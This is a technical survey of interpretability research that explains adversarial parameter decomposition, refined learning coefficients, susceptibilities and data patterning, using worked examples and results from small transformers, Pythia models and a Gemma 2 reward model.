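Random ablations can miss rare failures. Suppose the output breaks only when ten particular subcomponents, all marked as unneeded, fall below a tenth of their full strength at once. Random multipliers would produce this combination about once in 10 billion tries. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in the 2026 paper, also uses gradients to search for the allowed multipliers that damage the output most. Training then has to make the decomposition robust to both random and adversarial multipliers.

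VPD adds another penalty because a rank-one subcomponent can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms write to the same direction u but read from different directions v₁ and v₂, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ also has rank one. Suppose each mechanism is needed on 50 tokens, with no overlap. The combined subcomponent is needed on all 100 tokens, so the total importance is the same whether or not the method separates them. The added penalty multiplies each subcomponent's number of uses by log₂(1 + uses). The result is 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 666 for the combined subcomponent and 2 × 50 × log₂ 51 ≈ 567 for the separate ones, so the penalty favours separating them.

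The first requirement holds exactly in VPD. The method treats the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as an extra component that is never needed, and includes it in the ablations. A separate penalty keeps this difference small. The importance predictor is much larger than SPD's and uses activations from every layer and text position.

### A small language model

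Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were in use after training, and the average text position needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

The next table shows how well the decomposition reproduces the model without the extra components for leftover weights. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

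| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Loss falls slowly late in training, so training to a loss just 0.01 higher takes much less compute. Keeping only the needed subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, which suggests that the others together help lower it.

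The decomposition is much less robust to adversarial ablations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the most damaging ablations make the network confidently wrong.

### Comparison with transcoders

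A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of an MLP layer using a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. A per-layer transcoder reproduces the outputs of one MLP, while units in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several. Both are activation-based methods because they reproduce a layer's outputs without dividing up its weights.

The researchers replaced all four MLPs with each kind of decomposition. VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same level of sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. This comparison favours VPD because it is trained directly to preserve the model's final output, whereas standard transcoders are trained to reproduce activations layer by layer. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD's lead disappeared, though it held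 up better than the transcoders on objectives other than the one it was trained on.

To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to identify the odd one out. VPD did about as well as standard transcoders, provided that they ignored importances below 0.1. VPD did better than transcoders trained on the final output.

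VPD's clearest advantage is that it resists feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. The researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy barely changed. For transcoders, the number of active units grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This supports the argument about ablating subcomponents in any combination, because narrow copies of a general mechanism would interfere with each other when switched on together. It's also some evidence that the subcomponents reflect structure in the network, though a stable count doesn't show that each one is a real mechanism.

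### Attention across several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a computation can involve several heads. A subcomponent of a query or key matrix can write to every head in its layer. Within one head, the attention score between a position t and an earlier position t′ is, up to a constant scale, a sum over pairs of query subcomponents c and key subcomponents c′:

score = Σ (v_c · h_t)(u_cᵀ R u_c′)(v_c′ · h_t′).

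Here h is the activation vector at each position, u_c and u_c′ are the parts of the write directions that belong to this head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. A pair contributes only if both subcomponents respond to the text and their write directions match at that distance.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent was needed on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Their interaction was strongest at short distances in several heads, which suggested that they made the heads attend to recent tokens. When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent to test this, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attended to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent in the layer had no visible effect. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a study of single heads might have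 attributed the behaviour to that head alone.

Another pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". The query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but usually matters only when "it" or "there" comes earlier in the text, as expected from the product in the formula. The detector is rather crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

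### How the model predicts a pronoun

After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and recalculated their importances for this one prediction. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly the remaining subcomponents affected each other.

With adversarial ablations, 150 subcomponents remained, and two paths made the largest contributions to "her". One starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP, and uses last-layer attention to carry gender information to the position of "lost". Ablating the attention output subcomponent on this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun.

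Without adversarial or random ablations, the same procedure kept only six subcomponents, almost all from these two paths. Used alone, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full model. But adversarially ablating everything else reduces that probability to less than 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out the parts of the network that suppress competing predictions.

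For another circuit, the adversarial test predicted the effect of an ablation on the full model much better than simply turning off all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The full model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547 after an opening bracket and two variables, and ablating a group of attention subcomponents reduces this to 0.015. Ablating the same group in the adversarially pruned circuit reduces the probability to 0.021 when the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are adversarially ablated, but leaves it at almost 1 when they are all turned off.

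Even the larger circuits are incomplete. Adversarial ablation still lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443, and the researchers don't try to explain all 150 subcomponents. The choice of subcomponents doesn't rely on local slopes, but the connections between them come from gradients, so they can be wrong where attention is saturated.

### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent is part of the algorithm, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. They replaced the write direction of one of them so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o", making a surprised face.

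The new write direction was −αû, where û is a unit vector in the direction that raises the probability of "o". It has a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading is negative when it is active. For example, with α = 3 and a reading of −2, the subcomponent adds 6û to the model's activations.

The edit worked, but ordinary training usually did better. The researchers compared it with LoRA adapters, which are low-rank weight changes learned from examples. An adapter trained on 10 examples affected the tokens around an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but affected text in general more. One trained on 947 examples was better on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that a person can use the decomposition to change a behaviour, but not that this is the best way to do it.

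### Cost, tuning and error

The main objection to APD was the amount of computing resources it needed. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* estimates that its memory use could grow with the square of the number of parameters in the worst case. Rank-one subcomponents solve much of this problem, but VPD adds a large network to predict importance. Judging by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. The researchers describe the language model as small and suggest saving compute through engineering improvements, or by decomposing a model only on the data relevant to one question. It is not yet known whether either would make the method practical for a model of commercial size.

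Sensitivity to settings has decreased but not disappeared. Choosing β₃ is easier than choosing k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey argue that even a tiny positive β₃ would be enough in an ideal case with no noise and no influence from unused mechanisms, but real networks don't meet those conditions. VPD has five loss terms to balance, and its developers are not confident that they have chosen the best ones.

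The remaining error is harder to dismiss because the method is mainly meant to ensure that the parts it labels unneeded really are unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be undesirable. Unused circuits in superposition each produce a little interference, and an adversarial search can add it up until the output changes. Requiring full robustness would therefore mark many nearly idle circuits as needed and make the description much longer. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that researchers are likely to perform. This is a sensible reason to tolerate some failures, but it doesn't establish how many. They agree that current robustness is too low and don't know whether it is high enough to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model.

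### Whether real networks have mechanisms

In a toy model, researchers can compare the components with mechanisms they already know. They have no known mechanisms to compare against in a language model, and its computation may not divide neatly into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input, since decomposition would otherwise be impossible. They acknowledge that calling the resulting components true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models, but they think components that meet all four requirements would be strong candidates.

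Each input needs only a small share of the subcomponents, and the number in use is stable. Both findings support the assumption. But the boundary between needed and unneeded is partly a choice, because subcomponents affect the output to different degrees. A researcher who tolerates less error must include more of them. The effective parameter count depends similarly on its loss cutoff. The researchers propose replacing the importances with a scale that shows which subcomponents to include at each level of accuracy.

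The division can also depend on the architecture. A computation that one network performs in a single layer may have a higher total rank in a network that spreads it over several, so measuring simplicity by rank would treat the second mechanism as more complex even if the two do essentially the same thing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* speculates that a version of the local learning coefficient restricted to some of the weights might be a better measure.

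## Learning coefficients and susceptibilities of single components

Researchers can measure the learning coefficient of one part of a network by holding all the other parameters fixed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) did this for attention heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, and also measured the coefficient on particular kinds of data, such as computer code. Later, researchers measured how components respond to small changes in the data, and used these responses to choose training data that would change a network in a particular way.

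### One component, one kind of data

Let v be the parameters of one component and u all the others, with trained values v₀ and u₀. Let L′ be the average loss on a chosen data set. The refined learning coefficient is the exponent with which

V(ε) = volume of the settings v near v₀ for which |L′(u₀, v) − L′(u₀, v₀)| < ε

shrinks as ε goes to zero. The coefficient is weight-refined if v is only part of the network, and data-refined if L′ comes from data other than the training data. It can be both. The estimation procedure is the same as for the ordinary LLC, except that the sampler changes only v and uses the loss on the chosen data.

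The refined coefficients of separate components can add up to more than their joint coefficient. For the loss (u + v)², u and v each have a coefficient of ½ when the other is held fixed. Their joint coefficient is also ½, because the loss stays constant only when u and v change by opposite amounts.

A component's coefficient depends on the data. Suppose a component has two weights, a and b, and the loss rises by a² on prose and by a² + b² on code. The coefficient is ½ on prose and 1 on code, because b affects only the loss on code. On a mixture of 90% prose and 10% code, the loss rises by a² + 0.1b², so the coefficient is also 1. Any nonzero share of code would give the same coefficient, because the coefficient is defined in the limit of small ε. The coefficient on code alone therefore can't exceed the coefficient on the mixture if the trained parameters minimise the loss on both kinds of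 text.

Estimates do not always follow this rule, because they also depend on how steeply the loss rises. With the sampler's usual settings, a direction in which the loss rises as cu² contributes nβc/(2nβc + γ) to the estimate. If 2nβc equals γ, the contribution is ¼. If c is ten times as large on code, the contribution rises to 0.45. A higher estimate on code can therefore mean that code constrains more directions, or that it constrains the same directions more tightly.

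### Stages of training

Several of the same researchers had already tracked the LLC of whole networks during training, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained pairs of x and y that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict y for a new x.

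The researchers estimated the LLC at many points in training and lightly smoothed the resulting curve. They placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages for each model. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that coincided with these stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
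| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Began to use position, and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer |
| Language 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the prompt's examples |
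| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–320,000 | Got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights went to zero |
| Regression 5 | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A first-layer head records at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". The induction head uses this record to find "Potter" and predict it again. These two kinds of head form the induction circuit.

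Some changes matched the stages closely. The language model's predictions were most similar to two-token frequencies at about the end of the first stage. The induction circuit matched the stages less closely, because its heads began to read from and write to shared directions during the second stage, before their attention patterns changed.

The LLC fell during the third language stage and the third and fourth regression stages. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that part of the fall in the regression model happened because normalisation weights went to zero. Once such a weight is zero, later weights applied to the same coordinate multiply zero and can take any value, as with a neuron that never fires. If so, the change in the weights caused that part of the change in degeneracy rather than resulting from it.

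The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will sometimes move to a solution with lower loss and a higher LLC as it sees more data. This resembles the stages in which the LLC rose. A fall in the LLC at equal loss would also reduce the free energy, but the researchers say that fully explaining the stages in which the LLC fell is an open problem.

Most of this evidence is about timing. Many things change during training, and the researchers looked for changes that matched boundaries they had already drawn, so some matches could be coincidences. Other training runs went through similar stages, which makes the boundaries more credible but doesn't show what causes them. In the published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), the researchers replaced "Drives" in the title with "and", and described the evidence as "suggestive" in the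 abstract. They say future work should try to establish a causal connection.

### How attention heads diverge

Wang and colleagues applied the refined coefficients to the same kind of language model, which has eight heads in each layer. They first labelled the heads by their behaviour. Some attended mainly to the previous token, some to the current token, and two were induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because ablating them mostly made the model worse at predicting multigrams, which are common token sequences that may contain gaps.

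The heads' weight-refined coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into the same groups as the labels. In the second layer, multigram heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams, while heads that followed simple procedures such as induction or bracket matching had lower coefficients. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as an amount of information, since a long list of phrases takes more bits to specify than a short rule.

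The researchers then predicted that induction heads would have higher coefficients on code, because code often repeats variable names and syntax. They expected lower values for heads that had memorised phrases uncommon in code. Both predictions were correct.

The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the ordinary training data, but one had a much higher coefficient on code, suggesting that it specialised in patterns common in code. To check, the researchers found the texts where ablating each head raised the loss most. The texts for the head thought to specialise in code contained more punctuation and special characters. This is better evidence than the curves alone because ablation is a separate test that intervenes on the head, but it relies on selected extreme examples.

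They also measured the heads' learning coefficients on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler multigrams. These coefficients were similar to those on real text early in training, but were lower from about the third stage. The researchers took this to mean that the heads lost information about simple multigrams as they began to work together on more complex ones. With support from other methods, they proposed a previously unknown circuit in which heads in both layers predict multigrams.

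Wang and colleagues can't verify the absolute values of their estimates, but they have some confidence in how the estimates rank the heads. They also relied on whole training curves instead of single values from the finished model, which isn't always possible because many trained models come without saved checkpoints. Ji and colleagues later compared component measurements with an independently identified circuit in a larger model.

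*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the LLC of a whole model predicts how far it can be compressed. It proved that the LLC appears in the length of a code for describing data with a singular model. When many nearby parameter settings give almost the same loss, the parameters can be described less precisely. The researchers compressed Pythia models by methods such as quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. The LLC estimates correlated closely with compressibility, in some cases linearly. This supports using the LLC as a measure of complexity, but a single number for a whole model can't show which component makes it complex.

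### Measuring a response to data

A data-refined coefficient requires a separate estimate for each data set. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibility, a measure that can cover many data sets, or even single tokens, using the same sampled parameters. It is named after the physical quantity that describes how strongly a material magnetises in a magnetic field.

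Suppose we replace a small fraction h of the training data with other data. Let L be the average loss on the original data and L′ the average loss on the new data. For a component, let φ be the rise in L when only that component's parameters move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the expected value of φ changes with h, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0.

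The angle brackets mean an average over parameter settings drawn from the posterior. Changing the data multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by a factor proportional to exp(−nβh(L′ − L)), so settings that do badly on the new data count less. Differentiating the reweighted average gives

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where Cov is the covariance over settings drawn with the original data. A researcher can therefore predict the response to new data without training or sampling on it.

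For example, suppose the sampler draws four equally likely settings of one component while all other parameters stay fixed. To measure the response to a single token, we use the loss on that token as L′:

| Draw | Rise in average loss φ | Loss on token A minus L | Loss on token B minus L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

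The mean of φ is 0.25 and the mean for token A is 0.8. Multiplying the deviations from these means gives 0.045, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.045, which average 0.025. The susceptibility to token A is therefore −0.025. For token B, the same calculation gives +0.0175.

We can check the first result by reweighting the draws directly. If nβh is 0.1, the formula predicts that the mean of φ will change by 0.1 × (−0.025) = −0.0025, to 0.2475. Multiplying the four weights by exp(−0.05), exp(−0.07), exp(−0.09) and exp(−0.11) and averaging again also gives 0.2475.

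The sign of the susceptibility suggests what the component does. Changes that damage the component overall also make token A harder to predict, so the component probably helps to predict it, which Baker and colleagues call expression. The same changes make token B easier to predict, which suggests that the component normally lowers B's probability, an effect they call suppression. They first subtract the component's average susceptibility over all tokens, so the signs are relative to that average.

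They also describe susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. This is only partly right, because a component can have a nonzero susceptibility even if its LLC doesn't change. Suppose the loss is w² on the original data and 2w² on the new data. The LLC is ½ in both cases, but the susceptibility is −Cov(w², w²), which is negative. The two measures differ because φ always uses the original loss, while the LLC on new data uses the new loss.

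### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on the 3-million-parameter language model. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets and calculated each head's susceptibility to every token. They then ran PCA separately on the two layers:

| Principal component | Share of variance, layer 1 | Share of variance, layer 2 | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
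| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Starts and ends of words |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences against word endings |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, among other patterns |

All the heads responded similarly along the first component. The second component separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. Relative to the average, the circuit expressed repeated sequences and the other heads suppressed them. The same separation appeared in all four training runs examined. The third component included three heads that earlier ablations had linked to bracket matching, but this correspondence was less clear.

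The method recovered the circuit without using its labels, which is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about how the model works. But the component that identified the circuit explained less than 2% of the variance in either layer. In a model whose circuits nobody knew, it would be harder to tell which small components were meaningful.

Susceptibilities also correlated very little with the change in a token's loss when the researchers ablated a head. They took this as a sign that susceptibilities add information that ablations miss, but it means a susceptibility can't replace an ablation as a test of what happens when a head is absent. The sampler also needs a separate run for each component, and researchers don't yet understand well how its settings affect the estimates.

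### Clusters of tokens

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It used 780,000 pairs of a token and its preceding context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. The susceptibilities of all the attention heads to a pair form a vector, and pairs with similar vectors affect the heads similarly.

Gordon and colleagues expected the tokens in such pairs to follow their contexts for similar reasons. They model the training data as a combination of patterns, and a pair's susceptibility vector as a weighted sum of the network's responses to those patterns. Pairs that share a dominant pattern should therefore cluster if the network has learned to respond to it. A pattern it hasn't learned would have almost no effect on the vectors.

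To find the clusters, they first removed the response that all heads shared, which had dominated the earlier PCA. They then connected each pair to its nearest neighbours in a graph and searched for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's total connection weight that leads outside it. If a group's connections have a total weight of 1,000 and 200 of that leads outside, its conductance is 0.2. The algorithm removed each group it examined before searching for the next.

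The search found 510 clusters, ranging from punctuation and prepositions to HTML tags and mathematical notation. Two kinds of result suggest that the clusters depend on more than the identity of the token:

- The same token could appear in different clusters depending on its use. An asterisk that meant multiplication was in a different cluster from one that marked italics.
- Different tokens with the same use could share a cluster. One cluster contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

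A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the pairs. This check is more informative than looking only at the strongest examples.

They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A cluster matched a feature if the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from other clusters. 259 of the clusters (50.8%) had a match. The two methods evidently find some of the same patterns, although the autoencoder features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The unmatched clusters are harder to interpret, because each pair belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several autoencoder features.

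Clustering by gradients, another alternative, starts like L3D from the slope of the loss on individual examples. Gordon and colleagues note that most clusters in an earlier gradient-clustering study each involved predicting a single token. Susceptibilities use sampled parameters instead of a single slope, so they can also respond to curvature and higher-order changes in the loss.

When the researchers calculated susceptibilities from larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters from Pythia-14M still had conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups. This suggests that the larger models respond to many of the same patterns, though not necessarily with the same circuits. A search for new clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358. The researchers suggest that sampling may be harder in larger models, or that these models may respond to more patterns,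 which blurs the clusters together.

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) has since extended component susceptibilities beyond neural networks, to Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers.

### Choosing data to change a circuit

Researchers can also work backwards from a desired change in the network to the data that should produce it. *Patterning* collects the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each quantity to control and one column for each example or token. If dh lists small changes in the weights of the training examples, the expected response is

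dμ = χ dh,

leaving out the factor nβ. To produce a chosen response dμ, the method uses the smallest suitable change, dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ.

In the earlier example, χ has a single row, (−0.025, 0.0175). To lower the expected value of φ by 0.01, we would raise the weight of token A by 0.27 and lower the weight of token B by 0.19. Multiplying each change by the token's susceptibility and adding the results gives −0.01. With several components, the pseudo-inverse also accounts for how one token can affect more than one of them.

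Wang and Murfet used this method to control the induction circuit. They selected the tokens that most strongly favoured it on the second principal component, then trained new language models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting.

With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With a multiplier of 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to repeated sequences. Ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

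The researchers changed the data and compared the results with ordinary training, so this is causal evidence that the selected tokens affect whether the circuit forms. As with the earlier bracket experiment, degeneracy may not be the reason, because changing the data also changes the gradients. Many of the selected tokens continue repeated sequences, so it isn't surprising that ignoring them prevents induction heads from forming. A comparison with repeated tokens selected by a simple rule would show how much the susceptibilities add.

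To choose the added sequences for the bracket experiment, the researchers looked for training examples whose susceptibilities near the two solutions differed greatly. One data set lowered an LLC that it was meant to raise. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. Another possible reason, based on the w² example, is that susceptibility leaves out the direct effect of the new loss on the LLC.

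### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

The quantity φ can also be something that doesn't belong to a component, such as the loss on another example. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain that this choice gives a Bayesian influence function, which estimates how training on one example affects performance on another. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used losses on groups of test examples to correct a bias in a reward model.

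A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores in further training. Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and often come to favour long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on about 75,000 such pairs.

They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which compares correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct in easy comparisons and incorrect in hard ones. They calculated the susceptibility of the loss on each group to every training pair, then weighted the pairs to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. If a pair's weight was negative, they swapped its preferred and rejected responses. A second version set separate targets for each of five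 subject areas, 15 in total.

The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark that didn't contribute to the susceptibilities.

| Test | Original data | 3 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

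The first version made the model more accurate on hard comparisons and less accurate on easy ones, as its targets required. This reduced the bias but did not improve overall accuracy. The second version improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but did worse on RewardBench 2. The researchers had looked at both benchmarks when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

As a side effect, the first version also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy comparisons that tested whether the model preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was more than twice as long. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When the researchers set the weights back to 1 and trained again, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points instead of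 44.1, which confirms that these pairs caused most of the drop.

The same weights worked on other models in the Gemma 2 family without recalculation. With the three targets, accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. It rose by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Reusing the weights avoids repeating a calculation that took about 2,000 GPU-hours for Gemma 2 9B.

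These results show that susceptibilities can help choose training data for a fairly large model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured only the model's losses, so they didn't test whether susceptibilities identify its internal mechanisms. The theory holds for small changes in the data, and theirs were far larger, so they used it as a guide to which data weights to raise or lower and chose the strength of the change by experiment.

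## Testing degeneracy measures against a known circuit

Refined learning coefficients separated attention heads with different roles in a 3-million-parameter model, but that doesn't show they would do so in a larger one. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They first found a circuit using interventions alone. They then measured the loss landscape around every attention head and MLP, and checked whether the components that mattered most were also the most constrained.

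### A circuit for closing brackets

The model reads nested brackets such as ( [ ] ) and has to predict the next closing bracket. The main version of the task has four kinds of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. A simple algorithm solves it with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, with the most recent on top. The top bracket determines which closing bracket is correct. Because the algorithm is known, researchers can compare the model's activations with the exact contents of the stack at every position.

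Pythia-1B only partly learns this skill. When the next token was a closing bracket, its top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, or 144 components in total. Ji and colleagues ablated each one, then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its normal preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. After further interventions, they assigned 26 components to five stages: encoding the token, updating the stack, reading the required bracket type, choosing the closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction.

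To test this account, they removed a 24-dimensional "stack" subspace from the outputs of eight components that were supposed to update the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the subspace. A linear probe would have been weaker evidence, because a probe could recover the nesting depth even from the untrained model's activations.

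The account is still incomplete. When the researchers kept only the subspaces they had identified in 24 components, the model retained 76.3% of its preference for the correct bracket. When they kept the leading principal components instead, it retained 90.3%.

### Summing curvature and counting directions

The researchers changed the parameters of one component at a time, measuring each change relative to the root-mean-square size of the weights in the same matrix. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions as the behavioural loss. The Hessian of this loss is the component's Fisher matrix.

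The Fisher trace is the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues μᵢ, so it adds up the curvature in all directions. The count is

q(s) = ½ Σᵢ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ),

where the scale s is the inverse temperature multiplied by the variance of the Gaussian that keeps the draws near the trained network. This is what the LLC estimator would return if the loss were exactly quadratic. At small s, q is approximately half of s times the trace. At large s, every direction with curvature well above 1/s adds about ½, and much flatter directions add almost nothing. Ji and colleagues call q at large s the "large-temperature count", although a large s corresponds to a low temperature.

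Suppose a component has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, and s = 1. Tripling the largest eigenvalue has very different effects on the two measures:

| Eigenvalues | Fisher trace | Count at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.01 | 101.01 | 0.750 |
| 300, 1, 0.01 | 301.01 | 0.753 |

The trace nearly triples, but the count rises by less than half a percent because the steepest direction already contributed almost its full ½. Raising s to 100 would increase the original count to 1.245 because the flatter directions would begin to contribute.

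In Pythia-1B, the count never levels off. It roughly quadruples with each tenfold increase in s up to a million, the scale used for the main results, and grows faster beyond that. The number of constrained directions in a component therefore depends on s, for much the same reason that an effective parameter count depends on the loss cutoff.

The researchers also measured the gain Fisher, or how sensitive the predictions are to the size of a component's output. If the output is multiplied by 1 + g, the divergence from the original predictions is approximately ½Fg² for small g, where F is the gain Fisher. They calculated all three measures for the 144 components at each of Pythia-1B's 154 released training checkpoints.

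### Agreement with ablations

At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger effects when ablated. The rank correlation (1 if two measures put the components in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated) was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. These estimates used s = 10, where the LLC ranking is almost identical to the ranking by Fisher trace (a correlation of 0.997). The 0.64 correlation is therefore evidence about total curvature rather than the number of constrained directions.

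The researchers next tested whether a component's geometry and its importance change at the same times during training. For each component, they correlated changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For the count and the gain Fisher, they also adjusted for the Fisher trace. The table gives the median correlations. For the last column, they replaced the component's own ablation effects with the median effects across all components.

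| Measure | All 144 components | 26 circuit components | 118 others | All 144, with median ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace follows the model-wide trend almost as closely as it follows the component's own ablation effects, so most of its 0.51 correlation with those effects reflects changes that the components share. Part of the correlation is specific to the component, because pairing its trace with the ablation effects of another component chosen at random reduced the correlation to 0.26.

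A component's trace can also change when its own weights don't. The researchers built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from another. On average, a component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in its trace. The layers before it, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the parts of the model that mainly process its output accounted for 44%.

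The count is more specific to each component, but it hardly tracks the growth of the circuit's components. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become more important along directions that are already constrained, as when an eigenvalue rises from 100 to 300. Even a perfect estimate of the learning coefficient would have this problem. If an output equals cθ and θ = 1, the learning coefficient is ½ for any nonzero c, but setting θ to zero has an effect that grows as c². A component's learning coefficient therefore doesn't measure how important the component is.

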